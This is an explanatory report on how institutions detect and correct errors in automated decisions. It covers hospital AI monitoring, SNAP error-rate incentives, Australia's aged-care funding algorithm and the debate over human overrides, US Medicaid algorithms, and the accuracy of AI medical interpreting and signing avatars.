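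Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, give the stricter figures, from a survey that 2,174 hospitals answered. Among those using predictive models, 65.6 percent had tested most or all of them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 53.3 percent monitored most or all of them after deployment. Another figure, 32.6 percent, is the share that had not tested most of their models for accuracy or bias and did not monitor most of them after deployment. The hospitals reported their own practices, and the survey did not cover how good the checks were. Predictive models forecast events such as a patient's deterioration, so a hospital can eventually compare the prediction with what happened. A translated discharge sheet is harder to check because there is no such outcome to compare it with.

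### The principal-agent account

Some institutions may have an interest in not finding out what their own records show. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, analyse this using the economic idea of a principal-agent problem, which arises when one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, but has different interests and does work that the principal cannot easily observe. For example, a homeowner who pays a builder by the day cannot tell whether the job needed as many days as it took. In their analysis, the principal is the public. The agents are public bodies, as well as private firms that the law requires to respect public interests when they make decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit.

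They expect such agents to go wrong in two ways. An agent may spend too little on accuracy, because the people it decides about cannot tell how much better it could have done. It may also concentrate on avoiding the errors that others will notice and blame it for. A court official who releases a defendant risks a scandal if the person reoffends, while an unnecessary detention attracts little attention. Automating the decision does not remove these incentives, since somebody still chooses the data and decides which errors matter most.

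One of Cofone and Strandburg's examples is PredPol, a program that forecasts where crimes will occur. More than 99 percent of its predictions were false alarms. They say this is because police departments will complain about a missed crime but not about a wrong prediction. The incentive is plausible, but crime is also very hard to forecast, so the error rate alone doesn't prove their explanation.

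In this account, complaints can affect how an institution designs its system. An agency that expects many complaints about refusals has a selfish reason to refuse fewer people. If it makes complaining harder, it loses that reason as well as the information complaints provide. Cofone and Strandburg add that groups with less influence and fewer resources are less able to seek redress, so poor decisions about them are more likely to continue.

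SNAP, the US food benefits programme, offers a way to test the argument, although its decisions involve caseworkers as well as software and are not mainly an AI matter. Federal officials publish two measures of how well states run the programme. The payment error rate counts overpayments and underpayments to households that receive benefits, and a separate measure covers refusals, suspensions and terminations. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports that 17 percent of those decisions were inaccurate in fiscal year 2023.

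Under a 2025 law, the share of benefit costs a state has to pay will depend only on its payment error rate. States at or above 6 percent will have to cover between 5 and 15 percent of those costs, in most cases from October 2027. USDA (2026) put the national rate at 10.62 percent for fiscal year 2025. Wrongful refusals carry no comparable penalty, as the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, pointed out before the law passed. The Food Research & Action Center (2026), an anti-hunger group, observes that a state that refused every applicant would have a payment error rate of zero.

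The same group goes too far when it treats the overall error rate for refusals and terminations as the share of people wrongly turned away. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) gives that rate as 43.81 percent for fiscal year 2024, but that figure also includes faulty notices and procedural mistakes. The rate also leaves out some people because, as the group explains, a refusal counts as correct if the applicant could not get through to a caseworker for the required interview.

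The incentive to refuse people also varies by household. Corinth (2026), in *Paying for Payment Errors*, shows that a state lowers its payment error rate by enrolling any household whose expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate. A hypothetical state that pays 1,000 households $500 each and makes $50,000 of errors has a rate of 10 percent. If it wrongly cuts off a household that it was paying correctly, the rate rises to 10.01 percent, because total payments fall and total errors do not. If it cuts off an eligible household whose payment was wrong by $200, the rate falls to 9.97 percent. The formula therefore rewards states for keeping people whose circumstances are easy to verify and puts others, such as those whose earnings change every week, at risk of being cut off.

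Corinth also finds that a state can improve its measured accuracy by overpaying. Overpayments of $58 a month or less to an eligible household do not count as errors, but they increase total payments, so the error rate falls.

It is not yet clear whether states have responded by refusing eligible people. The number of households receiving SNAP fell by 9.9 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. The law's early rules give some states a stronger incentive than others to reduce their error rates, so Corinth compared the states and found no sign that caseloads fell further where the incentive was stronger. This method would miss a response common to all states, and the law also changed other things, including work requirements. The incentive that Cofone and Strandburg describe exists in SNAP, but nobody has shown that it caused the decline.

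Institutions often refuse to publish details of their systems, saying that applicants would game them or competitors would copy them. Cofone and Strandburg accept that these concerns are sometimes genuine, but argue that neither applies to error rates. They would require institutions to disclose how often they wrongly grant and wrongly refuse applications, and how these rates differ between groups. An unexplained imbalance would create a rebuttable presumption in favour of further disclosure.

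They do not regard every imbalance as suspicious. Denying food benefits to a family that needs them almost certainly does more harm than paying a family that does not, so an agency that cannot avoid errors should lean towards paying. An institution can publish these rates only if someone has worked out the right decisions for at least a sample of cases. SNAP's payment records alone could not have produced the 17 percent figure for inaccurate refusals and terminations, because the people refused or terminated were not being paid.

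## Authority to correct an error, and reasons for withholding it

An institution that knows how often its decisions are wrong must still decide who may correct a particular one. Human oversight of an automated system can mean at least four powers. Suppose an algorithm cuts a disabled woman's home care from 20 hours a week to 12, while the nurse who visits her thinks she needs 18.

| Power | What happens if someone uses it |
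|---|---|
| Refuse the output | The woman turns down the 12 hours and has no care at all |
| Pause it | She keeps her 20 hours until someone has looked at the decision |
| Demand a review | Someone else has to reconsider, and she gets 12 hours in the meantime |
| Replace it (an override) | The nurse sets 18 hours, and she gets them |

Refusing an automated output is useful when there is a better alternative. A physician who distrusts a translated discharge sheet can telephone an interpreter, but a woman who refuses an allocation of 12 hours of care has nothing to replace it. Pausing the decision protects her only because the algorithm was cutting care she already had. If she were applying for the first time, a pause would delay her care.

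The value of a review depends on what the reviewer is allowed to do. A reviewer who must put the same answers through the same formula will get 12 hours again. The power to demand a review is therefore not authority to correct an error, though the review may bring the case to someone who has that authority.

### Why knowledge and authority end up apart

In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (1992), the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling start from how hard it is to pass knowledge on. General knowledge, such as a price or a patient's age, is easy to pass on, while specific knowledge is hard, often because the person who has it can't easily put it into words. A nurse who has visited the same woman every week for years has a lot of specific knowledge about her.

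Decisions go better when whoever makes them has the relevant knowledge, so an organization can either pass that knowledge to the people with the right to decide or give the right to the people who have the knowledge. Knowledge sent up to head office arrives late and loses detail. But people further down who are given the decision may have different aims from the organization's, like a nurse who sees a patient every week and never sees the budget. Jensen and Meckling argue that an organization should look for the arrangement that minimizes the combined loss from these two problems. If it delegates decisions, it also needs a way to measure how people use that authority and to reward or penalize them accordingly.

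The philosopher Miranda Fricker describes a different obstacle in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), which is that sometimes the person who decides hears the truth and doesn't believe it. Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of a prejudice about the kind of person they are. An honest misjudgement of someone's credibility doesn't count. Her main example is Tom Robinson, the Black man on trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whose truthful account the white jury will not accept. Fricker also discusses people whom nobody asks, because others already assume their word is worth little.

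A better form or a longer visit may help when knowledge takes a lot of effort to pass on, but a better form may not help if the hearer is prejudiced, because they may disbelieve the extra information too.

### From interview to funding level in Australia

Australia has been running what amounts to a large test of these ideas. Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set how much public money an older person gets for care at home, under a programme called Support at Home. The algorithm is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire. The process has five steps:

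1. An assessor interviews the older person. This can take up to three hours in a complex case, and about 24 percent of assessments take place by telephone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, an account of a Senate hearing in April 2026.
2. The assessor enters coded answers, which can include the results of up to 11 established clinical tests of such things as memory and mobility.
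3. The assessor can also type notes into free-text boxes. These help in writing the person's support plan, but the algorithm doesn't use them.
4. The algorithm converts the coded answers into one of eight funding levels, worth from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. A second algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue.
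5. Another official, the assessment delegate, signs the decision.

None of this requires AI in the modern sense. The national audit office's (ANAO's) *Aged care single assessment system* describes the algorithm as rules-based, and HelloCare (2025) reports that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, which runs the system, insists it is not AI. The department's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, describes three layers. The first scores what the person can do, and the second scores how well existing help meets their needs. The third adjusts for "compounding factors" that make a person's situation more complicated than that of others with similar scores. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers, but an official noted in an October 2025 email that the Rules did not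 contain the regression equations (formulas fitted to earlier data) behind the third.

Delegates formally decide a person's classification, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026) says clinical delegates can approve a person for any level. But the Rules fix the criteria for each level, and the department reads them as leaving no room to choose a different level. An assessor who thinks someone classified at level 3 belongs at level 4 must still accept level 3. Julia Atkinson, a department official, told the Senate that the delegate's role is to check that the assessor has filled in the tool properly.

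That check can catch mistakes in filling out the form. If an assessor ticks the wrong box about whether a man can wash himself, a delegate who notices can request a correction within 42 days. But the assessor might tick every box correctly for a man who can wash himself only on his few good days. If the form has no code for that, the assessor can record it in the notes, which don't affect the man's funding. The assessor knows the level is too low and can't raise it. The government could change the rules, but officials see only correct answers and the level that follows from them.

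The department says that the algorithm allocates money according to clinical need. Measured against need, a level in the second case can be wrong even if the software applied the rules faithfully, though a lawyer might object that the right level is by definition the one the criteria produce.

In Jensen and Meckling's terms, the government chose to keep the decision and have the knowledge sent to it. Coded answers are general knowledge, which is easy to send. Much of what the assessor learned in three hours is specific knowledge, and the part that doesn't fit the codes reaches only the support plan.

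Assessors had more freedom until recently. HelloCare describes official guidance from May 2025 that let them accept or adjust the tool's results, and Atkinson told the Senate that they could override it during its trials. The manual that ended this freedom came out on 31 October 2025, the day before the new programme began, although officials told the Senate that the government had decided this in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the group that helped design the tool, thinks the result betrays what the group intended, according to HelloCare (2026).

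### What the inquiries found

At the April hearing, officials said that the department had registered about 800 requests for internal review since November. It had finalized 181 of them, and 24 of those (13 percent) had led to a different decision. According to later figures in Aged Care Guide, reviewers had affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, people had withdrawn 215 requests, and another 102 requests had no legal standing. The 132 changed decisions were 59 percent of those that reviewers ruled on and 24 percent of all requests in the four groups.

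None of these percentages is the algorithm's error rate. A reviewer may change a level because the assessor recorded an answer wrongly, and such a change is not evidence of whether the formula is right.

The number of requests has grown. David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by an opposition politician, cites department officials as reporting 989 requests in the first five months, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. That is about 14 times the earlier monthly rate. A new programme and heavy publicity may explain some of the increase, but probably not all of it.

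Officials could not tell the Senate how often delegates had challenged a result. That figure would have been among the most useful, because a delegate has read the whole assessment and has no personal stake in the money. Before the launch, the department invited assessment organizations to email their feedback, but collecting emails doesn't produce a count of disagreements by funding level or type of illness.

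The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on the system on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), Anderson found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not adequately explained how answers turn into results. He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, one on explaining automated decisions and opening them to review, the other on auditing them. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

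The Ombudsman's investigation did not test whether the funding levels were right or establish how many people had received a wrong one. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* attributes to Anderson the view that many of the outcomes were inappropriate, but this cannot be read as a rate. The Ombudsman's report does establish that the department was poorly placed to find out how many were wrong. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), a French account, says the Ombudsman criticized the department for making too little use of complaints to detect faults.

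The department answered by citing 22,000 trial assessments in 2023 and more than 200,000 in 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials had used earlier versions of the tool under earlier legislation. The department's papers also show that it hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the 2023 data. The consultants mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would work alongside human funding decisions. They said that judging whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human was outside their scope. They also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before it determined anyone's funding.

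The Hindustan Times article explains that the best way to validate such a tool is to assess many people, record the care they then receive, and check whether that care produced good outcomes. No published study does this for the Australian tool. Its designers instead had experts use the assessment answers to estimate how much support a person would need, and experts can disagree.

A Senate committee reached a view similar to the Ombudsman's in November 2026. Its interim report made 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to let a human override the algorithms at the point of assessment, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC News story. Senators argued that the tools frequently underestimate what people need. They heard from many people with reason to think so but, like the Ombudsman, had no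 measured error rate. Labor's senators declined to comment on the interim recommendations, and the inquiry will continue until November 2027.

### The department's case for uniform rules

The department gives serious reasons for withholding the power to override. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the Senate that under the old system people with similar clinical needs got vastly different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, assessors approved about 20 to 25 percent of home care packages at level four, then the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share was as high as 60 percent. Pugh also said that some people received more than they needed, and pointed to A$4 billion in unspent package funds. Because public money for aged care is limited, funds left unused in one person's account are unavailable to someone in the queue.

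Sam Rae, the aged care minister, made the argument from fairness in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (2026). He said people still conduct every assessment and automation only applies the rules, which have to be the same for everyone. In the department's view, clinical judgement still goes into the answers, and anyone unhappy with the result has 28 days to ask for a review.

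The regional differences are the strongest part of this case, because it would be surprising if one region's older people were that much frailer than older people nationally. But the percentages aren't adjusted for age, illness or remoteness, so they can't show how much of the gap was due to the assessors.

The unspent money is weaker evidence. People may leave funds unspent because they received too much or because they could not find anyone to provide the care. Head Topics reports that an MP put the new programme's underspend at A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, and that Rae blamed providers for expanding too slowly. If a shortage of providers explains unspent money now, it may also explain some of the earlier A$4 billion.

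Rae has also defended the new tool by saying that some people waited 10 months just for an assessment under the old system (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National*, 2026). That may be a good argument for a single, simpler assessment, but it has little to do with overrides, since changing a level takes minutes once the interview is over.

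Fricker's account supports the assessors less than it might seem to. Their professional opinion no longer counts, but the algorithm disregards all notes, whoever wrote them and whoever they concern, so that step involves no prejudice about a particular kind of person. Discretion leaves more room for prejudice. An assessor with the power to override must decide whom to believe, and may find an articulate retired teacher more convincing than someone with little English. If so, overrides would go disproportionately to people whom assessors already find credible, and Pugh's complaint about results that depend on the assessor would be partly a complaint about testimonial injustice.

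Uniform rules do not remove prejudice, though, because assessors choose the codes. If an assessor assumes that an old woman is exaggerating her pain and records it as mild, the algorithm will apply the same rule to her as to everyone else and give her too little support. The prejudice is now harder to find, because the record shows a correctly processed answer.

The department's prepared answers say that assessors may not override the result for First Nations people either, but should consider using culturally appropriate tests. In the first half of the 2023 trial, assessors rarely used some memory tests, including one of these, the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, until the department reminded them to. The algorithm may therefore be based on little data about the people this test serves.

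### Consistent errors in Arkansas and Idaho

American states made similar choices earlier. Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a disabled person received through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The state then gave the decision to an algorithm, which it defended as more objective than the nurses' discretion.

Colin Lecher (2018), in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, describes Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32 although her condition had not improved. Litigation over the cuts revealed two mistakes. The company that installed the software had used a version that did not account for diabetes, and a separate error in coding cerebral palsy produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their hours. Lecher also describes an assessor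 who recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. The answer was accurate, and checking whether the assessor had followed the form would not have caught the problem.

These errors were consistent in that people with the same codes got the same wrong result, so comparing assessors would not have revealed them. Dobbs could see at once that 32 hours were too few, but the nurses who used to set the hours could no longer change them. Lawyers were needed to get the information to anyone who could repair the software.

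In Idaho, the fault lay in how the state built its formula for setting care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented the people affected, writes in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted in Idaho ACLU Case* (2017) that the state based the formula on past records but threw out about two thirds of them because of errors and gaps. A federal court held that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy the constitutional right to due process.

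A state can treat all its own residents consistently and still give a person less support than a neighbouring state would for the same disability. An agency that examines only its own decisions will never notice the difference, so comparisons between states are useful. Upturn, a US research and advocacy group, made such a comparison of home-care algorithms in five states.

### Would recorded and audited overrides answer the department?

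As a middle course between a locked formula and the old discretion, Australia could let assessors override the result, make them record why, and check a sample of their decisions. Much of this is already in place. Assessors may still override the tool for a few purposes, such as end-of-life care, and the system prompts them for a reason when they do. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, officials regularly monitor these overrides to find assessors who go beyond the guidance. The same records could also help officials find faults in the formula.

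Overrides improve accuracy only if they correct more decisions than they spoil. In an invented example, the formula gets 100 of 1,000 assessments wrong, and assessors override 120 results. They correct 70 wrong results but spoil 50 right ones. That leaves 30 old errors and 50 new ones, so the total falls from 100 to 80. If they had spoiled 90 right results instead of 50, the total would have risen to 120. Nobody knows the real numbers for Australia.

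An audit could supply them. The department could send a second assessor to a random sample of the people whose level had changed, without telling this assessor what the algorithm or the first assessor had decided. Assessors whose overrides were rarely confirmed would need training or would lose the power to override. Jensen and Meckling say this kind of measurement has to accompany any decision an organization delegates. The audit would also show whether one region was much more generous than another, which is the department's main worry.

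The recorded reasons might be even more useful than the corrections. If dozens of assessors override the formula because it underrates people whose illness comes and goes, the department can add a code for such illnesses. Everyone who has one then benefits, including people whose own assessor didn't override the formula.

Cost is a harder objection to answer. Moving up one level adds between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year to a person's funding. If all 120 overrides in the example raised someone by one level, at A$10,000 each, they would cost A$1.2 million a year for every 1,000 people assessed. Most overrides would probably be increases, because hardly anyone asks for less care. Under a fixed budget, the money would come from funding for people still waiting, who numbered more than 106,000 at the end of June 2026. The department could require a second signature for each increase or set aside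 a fixed sum for increases. Either would limit the cost but leave some errors uncorrected.

An audit that reviewed only overrides would miss people whose assessor should have overridden the automated decision but didn't, much as a tuberculosis programme misses patients its software wrongly clears. Reviewing a sample of unchanged decisions would find some of these people and test whether assessors believe some groups less than others.

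Recorded and audited overrides would therefore answer most of the argument from consistency and some of the argument from cost. But they depend on competent assessors, and the Ombudsman found that the department had not verified whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*. This is a reason to check qualifications before restoring the power to override. The department cannot easily use it to justify withholding that power, though, because unqualified assessors would also be entering the answers the algorithm uses.

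The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only noted the recommendation. The government prefers a narrower process, limited to exceptional circumstances, which it expects to start in January 2027. In *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026), Rae explained that an assessment organization that thinks the tool has not catered properly for someone's needs will be able to refer the case for review to the head of the department, who will keep the power to replace the result.

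This approach has assessors pass their knowledge to the department one case at a time, so it depends heavily on how many cases the department can handle. By the April hearing, the department had finalized fewer than a quarter of the reviews people had requested since November. If assessors referred 1 percent of 200,000 assessments a year, the department would receive another 2,000 cases a year.

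## AI interpreting and translation

An Australian assessor who thinks the algorithm has set someone's funding too low cannot change the result. By contrast, when a doctor and a patient talk through an AI interpreter, either of them can clear up a misunderstanding in seconds by saying again what was misunderstood. But they have to notice the misunderstanding first, which is hard because each of them understands only one of the two languages being spoken.

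Suppose a doctor speaks only English and a patient only Amharic. The software transcribes the doctor's speech, translates the text and reads the translation aloud. The doctor knows what was said in English but cannot judge the Amharic, while the patient can judge the Amharic but doesn't know what the doctor said. When the patient answers, their positions reverse.

The table gives four possible errors. Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues found the second in a test (*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, 2026). Lopez Vera suggests the fourth as a hypothetical case (*Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting*, 2026). The first and third are invented.

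| What the speaker means | What the listener hears | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor asks whether the patient's left ear hurts | A question about the patient's left year | The patient, because it makes no sense |
| The doctor mentions something to do every morning, even without a headache | "If you don't have a headache every morning" | The patient, if it seems odd enough to query |
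| The doctor asks about allergies to medicines | A question about allergies to foods | Neither, if the answer is no |
| The patient describes pressure in the chest | A mention of discomfort in the chest | Neither |

In a conversation, unlike on a discharge sheet, the reply can expose a mistake. Suppose a doctor's question about drug allergies is translated as a question about food allergies. If the patient answers "peanuts," the doctor will realize that something went wrong and ask again. But a patient with no food allergies will say no, and the doctor will record that they can safely take any medicine. Questions that need a full answer are therefore safer than yes-or-no questions.

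A patient who notices something strange has to say so through the same software. If the patient asks what the doctor means by "left year," the doctor may hear an odd sentence and be unable to tell whether the patient is confused or the software made a mistake.

An on-screen transcript can help a doctor catch some errors. *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes an interpreting app, built at UTHealth Houston, that displays a transcript and a translation as people talk. A doctor who glanced at the transcript would see "year" where they had said "ear" and could repeat the question. The transcript would not help with the allergy question if the software transcribed the English correctly and then mistranslated it.

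### What a human interpreter adds

An interpreter hears a doctor's question in English and the patient's answer in Amharic, so they can tell when the two don't match. They can then interrupt the doctor, ask the patient to explain, or correct their own last sentence. In Lopez Vera's example, a patient uses an idiom for chest tightness, and the doctor, hearing only "discomfort," decides it can wait. A trained interpreter would ask what the patient meant. Lopez Vera argues that AI systems deliver a doubtful translation as confidently as a good one.

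Developers could build software that asks questions too. Singh and colleagues say that LingualAI can detect when a translation is uncertain and bring in a human interpreter, but their trial did not test this.

However, the doctor and patient can't check a human interpreter any better than they can check an app. If an interpreter mishears "fifteen" as "fifty" and doesn't realize it, no one may notice. In simulated visits in English and Spanish, Rabotin (2026) found that AI note-taking software copied interpreters' mistakes into the patient's record.

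Hospitals deal with this by testing and training interpreters before they start work, and professional ethics require interpreters to admit doubt. The case for human interpreters therefore depends on how often they make mistakes they don't catch themselves, compared with the software.

### Two trials and what they could detect

Singh and colleagues compared LingualAI with two certified interpreters, using scripts they wrote for three simulated visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic. The scripts had 18 lines for the clinician and 15 for the patient, which native speakers of English and Spanish recorded. LingualAI and the interpreters translated every line. Nine bilingual clinicians scored the recorded translations from 1 to 5 on 12 qualities. They were not told which translations came from the app, but its synthetic voice may have revealed this.

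The researchers decided in advance that LingualAI would count as no worse than the interpreters on a quality if they could be confident it trailed by less than 0.3 points. It met this standard for terminology, completeness and preserving the meaning, but not for the other nine qualities. For meaning, the interpreters averaged 4.82 and LingualAI 4.70. In line-by-line comparisons of clinicians' scores for meaning, 65 percent were ties, the interpreters scored higher in 22 percent, and LingualAI scored higher in 13 percent. The gap was much wider for fluency (4.86 against 3.72) and for the clinicians' confidence in using the translation (4.82 against 4.22).

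The app preserved meaning about equally well in both directions. The supplement *Stratified Results for Clinician and Patient Statements* reports scores of 4.77 for the interpreters and 4.71 for the app on the clinician's lines. But the interpreters' advantage in vocabulary and cultural appropriateness came mainly from the patient's lines, which a doctor would rely on for a diagnosis.

These are good results for the app, but average scores can hide rare and dangerous errors. A system that translated 99 lines perfectly and got one completely wrong would average 4.96, which is higher than the certified interpreters' average. The clinicians also disagreed with each other quite often, and only four of them scored the third visit.

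The raters knew both languages and the context, so they could catch a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning, which neither person in a real visit could do. They could not catch a misunderstanding that builds up over several exchanges, because the script fixed the patient's next line and a mistranslated question could never lead to a wrong answer. The trial also left out background noise, interruptions and emotion. Singh and colleagues did not ask patients for their views, which they list as something to add in future.

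Feinberg and colleagues tested the voice mode of Google Translate on speech from real clinics, but not during real visits. They took 14 passages from recordings of doctors talking to outpatients, keeping every "um" and unfinished sentence. A researcher read each passage into the app on an iPhone, once for each of six languages, and interpreters translated the original recordings. Professional translators then translated both versions back into English, and a clinician who did not know which version was which judged whether the errors mattered medically.

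| Language | Google Translate: passages with a clinically important error (of 14) | Interpreters: passages with a clinically important error (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 4 | 3 |
| Arabic | 5 | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 | 0 |
| All six | 28 of 84 (33.3%) | 4 of 84 (4.8%) |

In one passage, a doctor explained that the body can attack itself, as in rheumatoid arthritis, and the translation used the term "self-prevention." Some errors were harmless; the clinician did not object, for instance, when "cyst" became "swelling."

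The 33 percent figure is a share of passages, not of sentences. The passages averaged 78.5 words, and one serious error was enough to fail a whole passage. This is one reason Google Translate looks so much worse here than LingualAI does in the Houston trial, where clinicians scored single lines. The speech was also messier, and developers have much less data for four of the six languages.

The comparison was unfair to the interpreters in one respect. They worked from recordings of up to 140 words, so they could not stop or question a doctor, which is their main advantage over software. None of them held national certification, and the Amharic result depends on one interpreter, who made nine translation errors in 14 passages. The app had an advantage too, because it was tested on a researcher reading aloud instead of a doctor speaking in a busy clinic. With only 14 passages, the results for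 any one language are rough, and newer systems may do better.

Like the Houston raters, the reviewers could catch errors that sounded sensible, although translating a passage back into English can itself introduce or hide errors. The study covered only speech from doctor to patient, so the reviewers could not assess the translations that doctors hear. Those may well be worse, since Lopez Vera cites a systematic review that found AI translation much less accurate into English than out of it, particularly from non-European languages. Feinberg and colleagues did not ask patients for their judgements either.

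*Wearable Real-Time Translation in Rhinology* (2026) describes mock visits with two consumer devices, Apple AirPods (in Spanish and Mandarin) and Meta's AI glasses (in Spanish). Medical interpreters graded every sentence, so they could catch changes of meaning in either direction. But medical translators played both the doctors and the patients, so the speakers knew more than real users would. The researchers timed visits with a human translator but did not grade them for accuracy, so the study cannot show whether the devices made more errors than a person.

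*Study examines perceptions of AI and RVI language interpretation tools* (Paone, 2026) describes research by Mass General Brigham and other institutions on how Spanish-speaking surgical patients viewed AI interpreting and interpreting by video. HIT Consultant reports that the patients thought a "combination would be ideal." The head of No Barrier, which sells AI interpreting, took this as support for using AI first and humans second, but wanting both does not imply that order. In interviews like these, patients can report whether they felt comfortable and could follow the conversation, but they have no way of knowing whether the translation was right.

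Doctors' impressions are similarly limited. Feinberg and colleagues cite research on live consultations through translation apps in which health professionals said they achieved their goals in more than 80 percent of cases but were satisfied with the communication in only 54 percent. A hospital that recorded only whether goals were achieved would think the apps were working well.

*Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026) reviewed the wider research and found less evidence on live speech than on written translation, and that the evidence on speech was harder to interpret. Professional interpreters remain the standard for complex conversations. The two trials suggest that a purpose-built app can convey routine speech in Spanish almost as accurately as an interpreter, but the evidence is much less encouraging for languages such as Burmese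 and Swahili.

### How California's providers use AI

Hospitals that are cautious about AI mostly use it for written text. *AI and Language Access in Health Care* (Haynes, 2026), a California Health Care Foundation review of early projects, includes six case studies. None of the organizations described using AI to interpret live conversations between doctors and patients. Officials at the state's health agency explained that someone can check a written translation before a patient sees it, while in a live conversation "there's no time for a human to check or fix it."

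Checking can work well when the same person can detect and correct errors, as at Children's Hospital Los Angeles. Interpreters there used to spend up to two hours translating the papers for each discharge. An AI system now writes a draft, which an interpreter corrects in 5 to 10 minutes before the family receives it. The interpreter can read both versions and has the authority to change the translation. The system's vendor, Jaide Health, says interpreters rated more than 99 percent of the Spanish discharge summaries medically acceptable. The figure is encouraging, but it comes from the vendor and covers only one language.

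Other companies have gone further. Haynes reports that clinics at more than 150 sites in 12 states use No Barrier's AI interpreter. Opalite Health, whose customers use its software for clinical discussions, says a study with Johns Hopkins Medicine found its translations better than those of certified interpreters. The software also lets staff watch a conversation and correct the translation as it happens. This could catch errors that neither speaker would notice, if someone bilingual is watching.

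Haynes relied on published research and interviews with officials, health organizations, advocates and vendors, and did not interview patients as a group. This method is good at finding problems that staff already know about, such as poor coverage of rare languages, but it cannot find mistranslations that staff missed.

The review suggests dividing the work by risk. Humans would interpret discussions of surgery, mental health and serious diagnoses. AI could handle scheduling and directions alone, and could help with routine follow-up visits if a human interpreter was easy to reach. But nobody knows how risky a conversation will be until it happens. Lopez Vera's patient with chest pressure was at a routine appointment. If the software turns "pressure" into "discomfort," it also removes the doctor's reason to call an interpreter.

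### Signing avatars

A signing avatar is an animated figure that turns speech or text into signs. Deaf viewers who sign can tell immediately if the signing makes no sense, but the broadcasters and hospital managers who buy the technology often can't, because they don't sign.

Several Chinese television channels used signing avatars during the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. *The Promise and Pitfalls of China's AI Sign Language Interpreters* (2025), a Sixth Tone article by a deaf professor, reports that the professor's team transcribed the signing, translated it back and compared it with the original commentary. The team found that the avatars had lost or distorted a significant amount of key information. Deaf viewers generally could not understand the avatars, yet hearing commentators praised them as a rare example of technology doing good.

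The professor had also consulted on an avatar for a large Chinese technology company. The developers were keen to help deaf people but could not judge their contractors' work. The professor warned that the product would disappoint its users but had no authority over it, and the team did not fully accept the advice.

The article gives no figures, and avatars have had more than four years to improve since those Olympics. But some of the problems it describes come from the nature of sign languages. *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* explains that signers use the face, the head and the space around them as part of the grammar. In many sign languages, raised eyebrows turn a statement into a yes-or-no question, and a shake of the head can mean "not" even when the hands don't sign it. An avatar that copied the hands and ignored the head could therefore tell a deaf patient to take a medicine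 when the doctor had said not to, and the signing might look fine to a hearing doctor.

The patient might not notice that error either, because the instruction would still make sense, as with a plausible mistake on a discharge sheet. Captions would let deaf patients who read the written language comfortably compare the signing with the original words.

Some systems turn signing into text. A deaf patient who reads English has an advantage over someone speaking Amharic, because the deaf patient can check on the screen whether the software has translated the signing correctly. The doctor sees the same text but cannot compare it with the signing.

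Atwell, Bragg and colleagues (2025), in *Nothing about us without us*, surveyed 42 people around the world about sign language technology, of whom 21 were Deaf, 12 hard-of-hearing and 9 hearing. Most supported developing it, but all but one had concerns. The two most common were that hearing people would make money from it and that few deaf people were leading or contributing to the work. Among the Deaf respondents, 81 percent chose the first and 71 percent the second, while 52 percent worried about how well the systems performed.

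The survey had few respondents, so these percentages are only a rough guide, and signers who are less comfortable with writing may have skipped a written survey. It also asked about attitudes and did not have people judge any signing. Still, the answers suggest that better software alone would not satisfy many deaf people, who also want a say in what gets built and sold.

*Machine Translation for Sign Languages* sets stricter limits on the use of AI than most of the research on spoken languages does. It accepts AI signing for uses such as transport announcements if deaf experts have checked the quality, but holds that AI is never an adequate replacement for a qualified interpreter in medical consultations, legal interviews or immigration hearings.

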